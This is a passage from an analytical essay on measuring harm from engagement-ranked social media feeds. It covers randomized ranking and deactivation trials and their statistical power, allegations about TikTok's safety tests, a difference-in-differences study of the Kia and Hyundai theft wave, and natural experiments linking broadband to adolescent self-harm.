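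People in the filtered group also became lonelier. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that the hidden posts had kept users in touch with their friends and their own political side. If so, a ranking that looks safer could increase harm, and the fraction of harm attributable to the engagement objective would be negative compared with that alternative. However, the sample is small, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being in a much larger experiment built on shared software. The result is a reason to test a safer-looking ranking before adopting it, but it is little evidence of what hiding self-harm videos would do, because they are very different from insults.

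One proposal does target self-harm. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, describe a way to adjust any recommender's scores for a user in a suicidal crisis:

new score = predicted relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value

Vulnerability runs from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), and α and β set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. Negative scores are set to zero. A stable user's feed doesn't change, while a user in crisis gets fewer risky items and more comforting ones.

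The researchers tested this in a simulation with film ratings. Harmful films fell from 9.2% of the top ten recommendations to none. But the simulation used the same risk labels, assigned by a language model, to penalise films and to measure success, so the fall was almost guaranteed. At maximum vulnerability, the formula also reduced a standard measure of ranking accuracy by nearly a third, from 0.220 to 0.150. The simulation provides a precisely stated alternative that someone could test on people.

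### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

A simpler experiment is to get people to leave the platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group for only the first week.

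People who left Facebook for the full period improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041. Either gain would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

Deactivation answers the second question, about the platform, because it removes everything at once. People lose the ranking, but also their friends' news, group chats, advertisements and notifications, and they gain some free time. If they felt better because they had stopped arguing with relatives, a different ranking objective might not have helped. But a different objective might also help more than leaving does, by removing harmful posts while keeping contact with friends.

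The same ambiguity would affect a deactivation trial that counted injuries. If people who left the platform had fewer car crashes, the reason could be that they watched fewer absorbing videos or that they received fewer notifications.

### Why ordinary trials can't measure injury

Serious injuries from copying a feed are rare, so even a large trial will contain very few. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, or arm, of a trial is:

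n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two arms. The value 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

If one person in 10,000 is injured each year under an alternative ranking, and ranking for engagement raises this risk by 20%, then p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00012. The formula then gives about 4.3 million people per arm, followed for a year. There would be about 430 injuries in the alternative arm and 520 in the engagement arm. The two arms would need 8.6 million people in total, a quarter of all American TikTok users aged 10 to 19.

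Smaller effects require much larger samples, and detecting a 10% increase would take about 16 million people per arm. The following table shows the number of injuries expected in the experiments above, with all arms combined, at a risk of one in 10,000 a year.

| What the researchers changed | People | Period | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved hostile posts up or down on X | 1,256 | 10 days | 0.003 |
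| Hid toxic posts | 664 | 6 weeks | 0.008 |
| Assigned users to For You or a chronological feed | 4,965 | 7 weeks | 0.07 |
| Had users deactivate Facebook or Instagram | 35,442 | 6 weeks | 0.4 |
| Tested five alternative rankings | 9,386 | 6 months | 0.5 |
| Replaced an Indian platform's ranking with random posts | 8 million | 1 month | 67 |

In most of these experiments, probably no one would have been injured. Even the Indian experiment could have detected a difference only if the risk had roughly doubled or halved. Over a full year, it could have detected a change of about a quarter.

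Counting every injury, including ordinary falls and burns, would require a far larger trial. If one person in ten goes to hospital with an injury each year, and the ranking adds only two injuries per 100,000 people, the formula gives 3.5 billion people per arm. The researchers would therefore have to separate stunt injuries from the rest, which hospital records seldom allow. If the records identified only a quarter of the stunt injuries, the required number of people per arm would rise from 4.3 million to 17 million.

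Only the platforms can assign millions of people to different rankings. They would also need to match accounts with hospital records and death certificates, which requires the users' consent or a legal basis for using their medical data.

A smaller trial could measure exposure, because teenagers see dangerous stunts far more often than they get hurt copying them. A few thousand participants might be enough to show that a different ranking objective halves the number of these stunts in their feeds. Estimating how many injuries that would prevent would require a separate estimate of the risk per viewing, which wouldn't come from a randomized comparison.

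### When everyone else is still using the app

A trial with enough people could still miss much of the harm if it changes each participant's feed but not their friends' feeds. Felton (2026) makes this argument about teenagers' mental health in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, and argues that small effects in deactivation trials don't contradict the theory that social media greatly harmed teenagers, because the trials and the theory concern different things.

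Trials usually test what happens when people quit after years of use, but the theory is about what happened when teenagers joined. Quitting may not undo the effects of joining. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after she deletes the app. Similarly, in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on changed people's views, but switching it off didn't change them back.

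Trials are also short, typically one to three weeks, while teenagers use social media for years. This is a serious weakness for studying self-harm material, which can build up in a feed over months. A viral challenge may last only a few weeks, so a trial that begins after it has faded will miss its effects, however long the trial runs.

Felton gives most attention to the difference between a local intervention, which changes things for one person, and a global one, which changes them for everyone. Applied to ranking, the definitions are:

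local effect = average of (a person's outcome if only their feed changes − their outcome if nobody's changes)

global effect = average of (a person's outcome if everyone's feed changes − their outcome if nobody's changes)

Felton compares quitting social media alone to quitting smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers. One person who quits still breathes the neighbours' smoke, so a trial of individual quitters would underestimate the benefit of everyone quitting. Friends who still use social media can show a non-user their posts, pass on their low mood or stop meeting in person. News outlets and other institutions may also change in response to what spreads online.

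This argument applies well to challenges because people often learn of them from friends. In the Superman challenge in Hamburg, only one child in each group needed to have seen a video. Suppose five friends show each other everything they see, and each friend's feed has a 20% chance of showing a certain stunt under the usual ranking and a 10% chance under an alternative. If the feeds are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows the stunt is 67% under the usual ranking. Changing one friend's feed lowers this to 63%, and changing all five lowers it to 41%. An individual trial would therefore show a 6% cut in the group's exposure, although adopting the alternative for everyone would cut it by 39%.

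Trials that randomize individual users are even less informative about people who take risks to get an audience. Kalra notes that creators' incentives on TipTop stayed the same because only 1% of users had random feeds. A hiker posing at a cliff edge would have had almost as many potential viewers as before. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't measure how creators would respond if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

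But the global effect isn't always larger. Felton points out that widespread use can push companies to remove harmful content. And if one app stopped promoting stunts, creators and viewers might move to another.

Researchers can get closer to the global effect with a cluster-randomized trial, which assigns whole groups, such as schools, to each condition. Felton cites suggestive evidence from a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani that quitting has larger effects per person when groups quit together, though only about a third of the other group members quit.

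Cluster trials need even more people, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how similar its members' outcomes are. With 1,000 pupils per school and a ρ of only 0.001, the factor is about two. The sample would then grow from 4.3 million to 8.6 million people per arm, or 8,600 schools per arm.

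### What small effects still show

Felton defends the theory that social media is the main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since 2012. In Felton's summary, critics argue that many trials have found only small short-term effects on mental health from quitting, and that correlations between social media use and poor mental health also look small. They say the effects should be much larger if the theory were true, so other causes must explain most of the decline.

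Felton's reply shows that a large global effect could exist alongside a small local one, but it provides little evidence that a large one does exist. Felton accepts this and says the paper is not a wholesale endorsement of the theory. The trials still show how large the effects they didn't measure would have to be for the theory to be right. Suppose Facebook lowers its users' emotional state by 0.3 standard deviations. Leaving it for six weeks recovered about 0.06, so the other 0.24 must come from other people's use or from lasting damage that six weeks away doesn't repair. Together, those effects would be four times as large as the one the trial measured, which might be true but needs separate evidence.

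The weight a small effect deserves also depends on how the injury comes about. The recommender sends a distressed girl self-harm videos because of what she has watched, so changing her feed alone should remove much of that exposure. If a large and sufficiently long trial found no benefit for users like her, that would be strong evidence against the ranking as a cause. The same result would count for much less with a stunt that spreads through a schoolyard, because children can learn of it from classmates whose feeds were not changed.

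### Tests that companies run on their own users

Platforms constantly run randomized experiments, known as A/B tests, but publish few of the results. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter tests in which the engagement-based feed increased the time people spent on the platform compared with a chronological feed. Companies have a reason to measure time because they sell advertising, and they can do so without collecting health records.

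In its lawsuit against TikTok, New York alleges that the company ran two sets of such tests. In the first, which began in 2021, TikTok withheld a new safety feature from 10% of its American users to see whether the feature reduced time spent on the app, according to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026). The test affected about 15 million people. One of those who didn't get the feature was a teenager who died by suicide.

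That death doesn't show whether the missing feature made a difference. At a risk of one in 10,000 a year, a group of 15 million would have about 1,500 deaths annually even if the feature did nothing. Testing for an effect would require comparing the death rate in this group with the rate among the other 90% of users, around 135 million people. Over a year, a comparison of that size could detect a difference of about 8%. TikTok's groups were therefore large enough for the kind of trial that academics can't run. But the trial would have tested a safety feature, and would have provided little evidence about the engagement objective unless the feature changed how the app ranked videos.

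The second set of tests involved Algo Refresh, a tool that resets a user's recommendations. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that thousands of people who tried to use such tools, including children, got versions that didn't work and believed they had reset feeds that hadn't changed. The complaint says TikTok ran these tests throughout 2023 to measure the effect on viewing time and advertising revenue, according to *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests* (Tech Times UK, 2026). The complaint also quotes a product manager on TikTok's Digital Well-being team, who objected that the feature was about transparency and control and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

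TikTok disputes the allegations. In a court filing reported by Carville and Mekelburg, it confirmed that some users continue to get "the original experience" during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. TikTok says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

Withholding a safety feature from some users is defensible if nobody knows whether it works and the test measures safety. It is much harder to defend if the test measures viewing time. A placebo reset is even worse, because the people who press the button may be trying to escape harmful videos and have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

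If the placebo tests happened as alleged, their sample of a few thousand people would be too small to detect a difference in injuries but large enough to compare how many self-harm videos appeared after a working reset and after a fake one. Researchers could also use TikTok's logs to measure how much of a distressed user's exposure came from the viewing history that the reset was supposed to clear.

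## The Kia and Hyundai thefts

No trial of a feed has been large enough to count injuries, but a natural experiment occurred in the United States in the summer of 2022, when videos of teenagers stealing Kias and Hyundais spread on TikTok and other services. Many Kias and Hyundais lacked an immobilizer, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the right key is nearby. Nearly all other recent cars had one, so the videos made these two makes much easier to steal, while other makes stayed about as hard to steal as before.

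The other makes therefore serve as a control group. A count of stolen Kias alone would be misleading, because car theft was also changing for other reasons. USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023) mentions higher used-car prices, remote schooling and reduced policing, all of which would affect thefts of other makes too. Difference-in-differences removes such shared influences by comparing the change in thefts of the vulnerable cars with the change in thefts of other cars in the same cities and months.

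### Sixty cities before and after June 2022

*Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime* (Rollins, 2024) used records that Vice journalists had requested from the 100 largest US police departments. Sixty-three departments supplied usable monthly counts that separated Kias and Hyundais from other cars. Rollins dropped three cities and analysed the other 60 from January 2021 to August 2023, covering 17 months before the videos went viral and 15 months after.

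The date comes from Google searches for "Kia boys", the main hashtag, which jumped around 1 June 2022. Searches for "Kia theft" and "Hyundai theft" rose sharply about a month later, while searches for "Honda theft" did not. This order suggests that interest in the videos came before the wider alarm about thefts.

In 34 of the cities, monthly thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose from 0.22 to 1.76 per 10,000 residents, a factor of 8. Thefts of other cars went from 3.57 to 3.51, a factor of 0.98. Dividing the first factor by the second gives a rough estimate of 8.1 for the rise in Kia and Hyundai thefts relative to thefts of other cars.

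Rollins's full equation does the same for all 60 cities at once:

log E[thefts of car type i in city c in month t] = β(KHᵢ × Postₜ) + X꜀ₜ + αᵢ꜀ + γₜ

The two car types are Kias and Hyundais (KH) and all other cars. KHᵢ × Postₜ equals 1 for Kias and Hyundais from June 2022 onwards, and 0 otherwise. The α terms give each car type in each city its own normal level of theft, and the γ terms account for anything that affected all cars in a given month. X stands for local temperature and unemployment. Rollins fitted the equation by Poisson regression, which suits counts and handles months with no thefts. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the factor by which Kia and Hyundai thefts rose relative to thefts of other cars.

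Rollins's preferred estimate of β is 2.022, a factor of about 7.55 or a rise of about 655%. The 95% confidence interval for the factor is 6.4 to 8.9. Over the first 12 months alone, β is 1.95 and the factor is about 7. Rollins's later dissertation, *Three Essays in Labor Economics and the Economics of Crime*, describes the rise as "more than sixfold".

Rollins estimates that there were 64,000 extra thefts over the 15 months. But the paper's estimate of $210 million in losses, at $3,700 a theft, implies about 57,000 thefts, and its table of results implies about 67,000.

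A factor of 7.55 also gives an attributable fraction of 1 − 1/7.55, or 87%. If the method's assumptions hold, 87% of the Kia and Hyundai thefts in these cities after May 2022 would not have happened without the wave. This estimate is far better founded than any fraction calculated from a survey or case reports, but it covers thefts, not injuries.

### Checking the control group

The main assumption is that Kia and Hyundai thefts would have risen and fallen in proportion to other thefts if the videos had never gone viral. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two kinds of theft moved together before the videos spread. Rollins did this with an event study, which replaces the single β with a separate estimate for each month, measured against May 2022. The estimates for the earlier months were mostly indistinguishable from zero. They rose significantly in June and levelled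 off about eight months later.

Rollins also reports the average effect over successively longer periods. If thefts would otherwise have stayed steady, those averages imply the following factors for each three-month period:

| Period | Average factor since June 2022 | Implied factor for these three months |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| September–November 2022 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| December 2022–February 2023 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
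| March–May 2023 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| June–August 2023 | 7.5 | 9.3 |

Rollins dropped three cities, Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee, because Kia and Hyundai thefts there had already risen before June 2022. Keeping them would have made it harder to separate the periods before and after the rise. But dropping cities because of their early thefts also makes it easier for the rest to pass the check on earlier trends. Dropping Denver is debatable, since USAFacts found that thefts of other makes also doubled there in 2020. Still, dropping three cities out of 63 is unlikely to explain a sevenfold rise in the others.

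The videos could also have affected the control group. If thieves switched from Hondas to Kias, Honda thefts would fall and the estimate would be too high. If new thieves started with Kias and moved on to other cars, or the police were too busy to stop them, the estimate would be too low. Rollins finds some evidence of the second pattern, with about one extra theft of another make for every five extra thefts of Kias and Hyundais.

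### Friends in Milwaukee

The videos came from Milwaukee, so Rollins also tested whether thefts rose more in places with more ties to that city. Rollins measured those ties with Facebook's Social Connectedness Index, which reflects how likely users in two counties are to be friends. Kia and Hyundai thefts rose by a factor of 8.04 in the better-connected cities, which is 54% larger than the factor of 5.21 in the others.

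A separate analysis used FBI data from 825 police departments through the end of 2022. These data don't identify the make of a stolen car, so Rollins compared all vehicle thefts in places with more ties to Milwaukee and places with fewer. After the videos went viral, thefts rose 22% more in the places with more ties, and arrests for vehicle theft rose 16% more. Violent crime, drug crime and burglary showed no significant difference, but vandalism rose 6% more, possibly because of failed attempts to steal cars.

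The 22% figure is weaker evidence than the 54% figure because it doesn't compare makes. Rollins argues that the two results agree, assuming that Kias and Hyundais are 5% of cars. The paper says a 22% rise in all thefts would then require a 220% rise in thefts of those makes, but 22 divided by 0.05 is 440. Thefts of other cars probably account for some of the 22% rise, either because of the videos or because car theft was already following a different trend in those places.

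Facebook ties are also a proxy for other kinds of contact. Someone with many Facebook friends in Milwaukee is more likely to have relatives there, visit, and hear about the thefts in person. Rollins checked that poverty, income, unemployment, population and earlier crime rates didn't explain the result, but these checks can't separate the effect of online contact from that of in-person contact.

The pattern counts against blaming personalised ranking for the whole wave. Where people's friends live should affect what they see less in a feed of strangers' videos than in a feed of friends' posts. If friends passed the videos on, a chronological feed might have spread them too. But thefts rose more than fivefold even in the less connected cities, so something other than close ties to Milwaukee must have spread the idea there. That could have been a recommender or the news.

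Arrests give some indication of who responded. The extra rise in arrests in well-connected places was 27% among people under 18, 33% at ages 18 to 25 and 13% at ages 26 to 30, with no clear rise at ages 31 to 35. Rollins takes this as evidence that young people stole cars to win attention online. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but young people also use social media more and may be more willing to take risks, and Rollins acknowledges that the data can't separate these explanations.

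### From stolen cars to injured people

In February 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, linked the trend to "at least 14 reported crashes and eight fatalities" in *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, its announcement of a software fix. In April, attorneys general from 17 states and the District of Columbia still cited at least eight deaths (KETR, 2023).

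NHTSA's count was already far too low. According to Safety Research & Strategies' *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues; SRS Keeps NHTSA Apprised*, no single body appeared to be officially tracking these crashes. By the date of NHTSA's announcement, the press had reported 42 crashes, 27 injuries and 21 deaths, so the agency's count included only a third of the crashes and 38% of the deaths. Journalists later reported about 90 more crashes.

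The press missed most crashes too. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office ties thefts of these cars to 265 crashes in Minneapolis in 2022 (*Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia*, 2025), six times the number the press had found nationwide over 20 months.

The Minneapolis figures allow a rough estimate of crashes per theft. The city had 250 Kia and Hyundai thefts in 2021, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison publishes Minnesota Law Review article* (2026), and 836% more in 2022, or about 2,340. That is 11 crashes for every 100 thefts. If the same rate applied to Rollins's 64,000 extra thefts, they caused about 7,000 crashes in the 60 cities.

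The true number could easily be half or double that, because Minneapolis may not be typical and its police may have counted minor scrapes. The estimate also doesn't include the number of people hurt. That number can't be worked out from the press reports, because they describe one death for every two crashes, which must reflect reporters' interest in fatal ones.

Some of the known deaths are also hard to attribute to the viral videos. The earliest death in the press count, of a 16-year-old boy from Milwaukee, was in June 2021, a year before the videos took off. Four teenagers died in a stolen Kia in Buffalo in October 2022, and a police commissioner said only that the crash may have been linked to the challenge, according to Fortune (2023). If NHTSA counted that crash, it accounts for half of the eight deaths the agency reported.

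Many victims had no part in the thefts, so the harm they suffered was spillover harm. In July 2022 a stolen Kia hit a couple's car in St Paul and killed the wife. In February 2023 police arrested three 13-year-old boys after a stolen Kia crashed into another car and killed a 71-year-old man.

*The economics of crime deterrence* found that car thefts rose sharply in Washington State after a law restricted police pursuits, with no corresponding change in traffic deaths. This does not rule out a link between thefts and deaths, because fewer pursuits may have prevented some crashes, offsetting those caused by the extra thefts. A few additional deaths would also be hard to detect in a statewide total.

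### What else changed in June 2022

Rollins's β measures everything that changed for Kias and Hyundais, but not for other cars, from June 2022 on, including news reports, police warnings and conversations among teenagers as well as the videos. Rollins concludes that the results show how "attention maximizing social media algorithms" can increase exposure to criminal skills. However, the data don't record what any recommender showed anyone, so the role of the algorithms remains a reasonable hypothesis.

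The timing doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking either. Some of the videos had been online since 2021 without becoming popular, so their existence wasn't enough to set off a national wave of thefts. Ranking for engagement may have helped make obscure videos popular. But if TikTok used the same objective in May and June, comparing the two months can't show what would have happened under a different objective. The 87% is therefore closest to an answer to the first of the four questions, about the content, with the counterfactual that the videos existed but stayed obscure.

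Thieves had also been teaching one another before the videos spread. According to USAFacts, thefts in Milwaukee began to rise in November 2020, and by April 2021 Kias and Hyundais made up 71% of vehicles reported stolen there, up from 6% in 2019. The skill might eventually have reached other cities without the videos, in which case some of the thefts would have happened anyway, but later. Chicago's theft figures suggest that it would have spread slowly. Although Chicago is only 90 miles from Milwaukee, its thefts didn't rise sharply until almost a year after Milwaukee's had peaked, going from 551 in the first half of 2022 to 6,250 in the second.

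The effect of news coverage is harder to separate from that of the videos. Crime analyst Jeff Asher reported, in an analysis summarised by NCJA, a US criminal justice association, that the original TikTok video was up for less than two weeks. Yet the effect kept growing for about eight months. Other videos explain part of this, since Fortune (2023) reported new waves of thefts as more videos appeared. But newspapers were also reporting which cars were vulnerable, and some gave details of how thieves took them.

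The table of three-month periods allows a rough estimate of the videos' share of the extra thefts. If the videos' effect stayed at its June to August 2022 level, and news and word of mouth caused all the later growth, the videos would account for an average rise of 220% out of a total of about 650%, or roughly a third of the extra thefts. The share would be higher if the videos kept reaching new viewers, which they probably did, and lower if news coverage had already caused some thefts that summer.

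### The missing immobilizers

The videos could cause this many thefts only because the cars were so easy to steal. In 2015, immobilizers were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia models in the United States, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' models. According to NHTSA, about 8.3 million Kia and Hyundai cars had no immobilizer. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office notes that the companies did install immobilizers in Europe and Canada, where they are required.

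The flaw and the videos jointly caused the thefts. Cars without immobilizers had been on American roads for about a decade with no national wave of thefts, and the videos would have been little use against cars with immobilizers. Removing either cause would have prevented most of the extra thefts, so each has a large attributable fraction. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, said the crisis "started in a boardroom, traveled through the internet", as quoted in OPB's *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles* (2025).

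The repairs changed one of the two causes while the videos were still circulating. The Drive's *Hyundai's Anti-Theft Update Is Working, But Thieves Are Still Trying* (2024) reports that the software update drastically reduced thefts even though the trend remained popular. The update didn't stop every theft. OPB describes a man whose car had been stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix.

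The federal regulator, NHTSA, refused to order a recall in June 2023 because federal rules don't require immobilizers and the agency doesn't consider criminals' actions when deciding what counts as a defect, according to Top Class Actions (2023). In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general reached a settlement that requires Kia and Hyundai to offer free hardware repairs, which could cost more than $500 million, and to fit immobilizers in all future cars sold in the United States. The settlement was only with the carmakers, so it did not determine any platform's share of the blame.

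### Records that could isolate the ranking

As with the toy-gun craze, public view counts can't isolate the effect of the ranking. The Star's *A TikTok challenge went viral. This week, the consequences turned fatal* (2022) reported that a TikTok search for "the kia boyz" showed 5.9 billion views. Four months later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported more than 75 million views for the name of the challenge, and noted that the videos included warnings and footage of break-ins as well as instructions.

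The platforms' logs would be far more informative. The most useful record would be a daily count of views in each city, broken down by whether people found the video through recommendations, an account they followed, a search, a private message or a link from a news site. If thefts rose soonest in the cities where recommendations had shown the videos to the most people, and news coverage and private sharing were similar across cities, that would be good evidence that recommendations contributed to the thefts. If thefts instead rose soonest where the most people had received the videos in private messages, recommendations would matter less as a cause. Researchers would need logs from more than one company, because Vice found that the trend was widespread on Instagram, while most headline writers blamed TikTok.

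To isolate the effect of the engagement objective, researchers would also need the results of any tests running in June 2022 that gave some users a different ranking. Those tests could show how much the objective amplified the videos, but any difference in theft rates between the groups would be harder to detect because users would teach friends in other groups how to steal the cars.

Converting a change in exposure into a number of thefts also requires an estimate of how thefts respond to exposure. Rollins's figures suggest that a city with 10% more ties to Milwaukee had 3.1% more searches for "Kia boys" and about 2% more Kia and Hyundai thefts, so thefts rose about two-thirds as much as searches in percentage terms. If the same relationship held when a ranking change altered exposure, halving exposure would cut thefts by a little over a third. This is only an illustration, because searches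 are not views and people in cities with more ties to Milwaukee may have learned about the thefts offline.

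## Platform roll-outs, release days and bans as natural experiments

In the Kia and Hyundai thefts, a missing part divided cars into an affected group and a control group. Researchers who study suicide, self-harm or crashes seldom have such clear groups to compare, so they look for differences in timing or location that gave some people more exposure than others for reasons unrelated to their risk of injury.

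Suppose a telephone company brings fast internet to one town in 2010 and to a similar town in 2013, because the first is nearer to an old exchange. The teenagers in the first town didn't get connected early because they were depressed, so depression can't explain their extra exposure. Economists call an accident like this an instrument. It must change people's exposure, which researchers can check. It must also affect the outcome only through that exposure, which they can test indirectly but never prove. If it meets both conditions, the effect is a ratio:

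effect of exposure = difference in outcome / difference in exposure

Both differences compare the places that the accident favoured with the rest. Suppose the early towns have 20 percentage points more homes online and three more self-harm cases per 100,000 teenagers. Dividing 3 by 0.2 gives an estimate that connecting every home would add 15 cases per 100,000. But if one of the three extra cases is due to a new clinic that happens to be in the early towns, the correct estimate is 10. The division multiplies the bias by five, so a small failure of the second condition can badly distort the estimate.

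One advantage of these designs over most of the randomized trials is that they capture some of the effects of friends' use, because a whole town gets connected at once. Felton argues that trials that randomize individuals miss these effects.

### A music festival and the spread of Twitter

In March 2007, the year-old Twitter got a burst of publicity at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. People at the festival signed up, then their friends at home did too, and their home counties still had more Twitter users nearly ten years later. Du and Renault (2024), in *Social media and suicide*, used this chance difference in Twitter use between counties to test whether Twitter affected suicide rates.

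Du and Renault's instrument is the number of people in each county who followed the festival's account and joined Twitter that March. Counties that send people to a festival in Austin may be unusual, so they also controlled for the number of followers who had joined before March. In the 425 counties they studied, a 1% increase in March joiners was associated with at least 0.33% more Twitter users in 2015. They then compared each county's predicted number of users with the change in its suicide rate between 1999–2005 and 2008–2020.

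With all controls included, the estimate is −0.052, with a standard error of 0.045. The equation uses the logarithm of Twitter users and apparently expresses the change in suicides as a fraction, so the estimate implies that doubling a county's Twitter users would lower its suicide rate by about 3.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 9.7% fall to a 2.5% rise. The national suicide rate rose by 31.8% between 2001 and 2021. If the instrument is sound, doubling Twitter use could have contributed only a small part of a rise that large.

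The instrument may be invalid. Before Du and Renault controlled for age, race, poverty and unemployment, doubling Twitter use appeared to cut suicides by about 7.6%, a statistically significant fall. A more likely explanation is that suicide was rising more slowly, for reasons unrelated to Twitter, in the counties that sent people to SXSW. The controls removed about half of the apparent benefit. Du and Renault had no county data on gun ownership or drug use. If differences like these account for the other half, they could also be hiding a small harmful effect.

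The result is also weak evidence about teenagers, because Du and Renault couldn't analyse them separately. If teenagers accounted for one suicide in twenty and Twitter raised their rate by 20%, the county's total would rise by only 1%, well within the confidence interval.

Twitter also showed posts mostly newest first until 2016, so for the first eight of the thirteen post-festival years the study covers, most users didn't see a feed ranked for engagement. The study is useful evidence about the arrival of a social network, but most of what it measures predates engagement ranking.

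### Fast internet and self-harm

Hospital records from Spain suggest the opposite. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) studied the spread of fibre-optic internet across Spanish provinces from 2007 to 2019. Telefónica, the largest operator, laid fibre first where rivals threatened its business. In 2007 it had 36% of the older broadband market in Albacete and 80% in Teruel. By 2014 it had added about ten times as many fibre lines per person in Albacete as in Teruel.

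The researchers predicted the number of fibre lines in use from the number already laid by the previous year, whether or not anyone had subscribed, and compared that prediction with hospital diagnoses. They regard Albacete and Teruel as quite similar provinces, although Teruel's output per head was 40% higher. Their equations control for such differences and for trends that might accompany them. They also checked that a province's mental health in 2007 didn't predict how fast it got fibre.

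Among girls aged 15 to 19, more fibre broadband led to more hospital cases of anxiety, mood disorders, self-harm and attempted suicide. The researchers found no significant effect on self-harm among boys or on mental health diagnoses among people aged 20 to 24. The size of the effect is much less clear, because *El acceso a la banda ancha y la creciente brecha de género* (Fernández Kranz, 2025) gives far smaller figures in its summary of the version later published in a journal.

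| Effect of one standard deviation more fibre, ages 15 to 19 | Working paper, revised 2023 | Summary of the 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| All mental health diagnoses, both sexes | +24.5% | +2.94% |
| All mental health diagnoses, girls | +35.3% | +4.24% |
| Self-harm and suicide attempts, girls | +112.3% | +13.5% |

Each of the earlier figures is 8.3 times the later one, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the same estimates instead of obtaining new ones. Fernández Kranz gives the standard deviation as 0.067 lines per inhabitant, and the working paper's percentages imply the same value, so a different standard deviation does not appear to explain the ratio.

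The attributable fraction depends heavily on which figure is used. Going from no fibre to 0.2 lines in use per inhabitant is an increase of three standard deviations. Under the later figure, that increase would add self-harm cases equal to about 40% of the average number among girls. Under the earlier one, it would add more than 300%. Girls' diagnoses rose fivefold between 2012 and 2019, so fibre would account for a modest part of the rise under the later figure and most of it under the earlier one.

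The boys' records suggest that fibre explains only a modest part of the rise in girls' self-harm diagnoses. Boys' diagnoses quadrupled over the same seven years, and the researchers found no significant effect of fibre on them. Something else must have driven most of the boys' increase, such as a change in how hospitals recorded self-harm, and it probably affected girls too. Fernández Kranz reports that the findings hold after controlling for changes in classification and diagnostic practice. Those controls may have kept such changes from biasing the estimate of fibre's effect, but they don't show that fibre caused the whole rise.

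Changes in diagnosis affect death counts less. Fernández Kranz reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in fibre raised deaths from suicide or self-harm by 8.52% among girls aged 15 to 19. The number of deaths is small, however. If 20 girls died in an ordinary year, the increase would be fewer than two deaths across all of Spain's provinces. The working paper describes the evidence on deaths as suggestive, which seems right.

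Surveys of Spanish pupils suggest that girls with more access to fibre slept less, did less homework, saw less of family and friends, and found it harder to disconnect. The researchers found no rise in online bullying. Absorbing feeds or streamed television could explain these results equally well, and Netflix and HBO spread in Spain in the same years as Instagram.

*Lost in the Net?* (Donati, Durante and colleagues, 2022) makes it harder to attribute harm to the feeds. It examines an earlier technology, broadband over telephone lines, using Italian hospital records from 2001 to 2013. Towns farther from a major telephone exchange cost more to connect and usually got broadband later. The exchanges long predated the internet, so distance from one should have started to affect mental health only when broadband arrived.

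If remote towns had simply been following a different trend in mental health, distance from an exchange should have predicted mental disorders even in towns that still had no broadband. Donati and colleagues found that it didn't. In the full sample, broadband increased several disorders among people born between 1985 and 1995, as well as self-harm and compulsory hospital admissions. It had little harmful effect on people born between 1974 and 1984. The published version, *Lost in the net?* (2025), reports an overall effect of 0.08 standard deviations on the younger group.

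The Italian results call for caution because they depend heavily on the method. A simple comparison of towns with more and less broadband shows almost no relationship between broadband and depression or anxiety among young men. The estimate based on distance implies that full coverage would raise a town's chance of having at least one such case in a year by 37 percentage points. Donati and colleagues explain that the simple comparison may hide harm, because richer towns got broadband early and had healthier children. They add that the instrument measures the effect only in towns where distance decided when broadband arrived. Both points are reasonable, but a small bias would also produce a gap this wide after the division described above.

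Donati and colleagues point out that few Italians used social media for most of that period. If broadband still raised self-harm, then games, forums, lost sleep or something else online can raise it without an engagement-ranked feed. Recommenders therefore may not account for all of the Spanish increase, which came with a newer kind of broadband.

### Twitter, Facebook and hate crime

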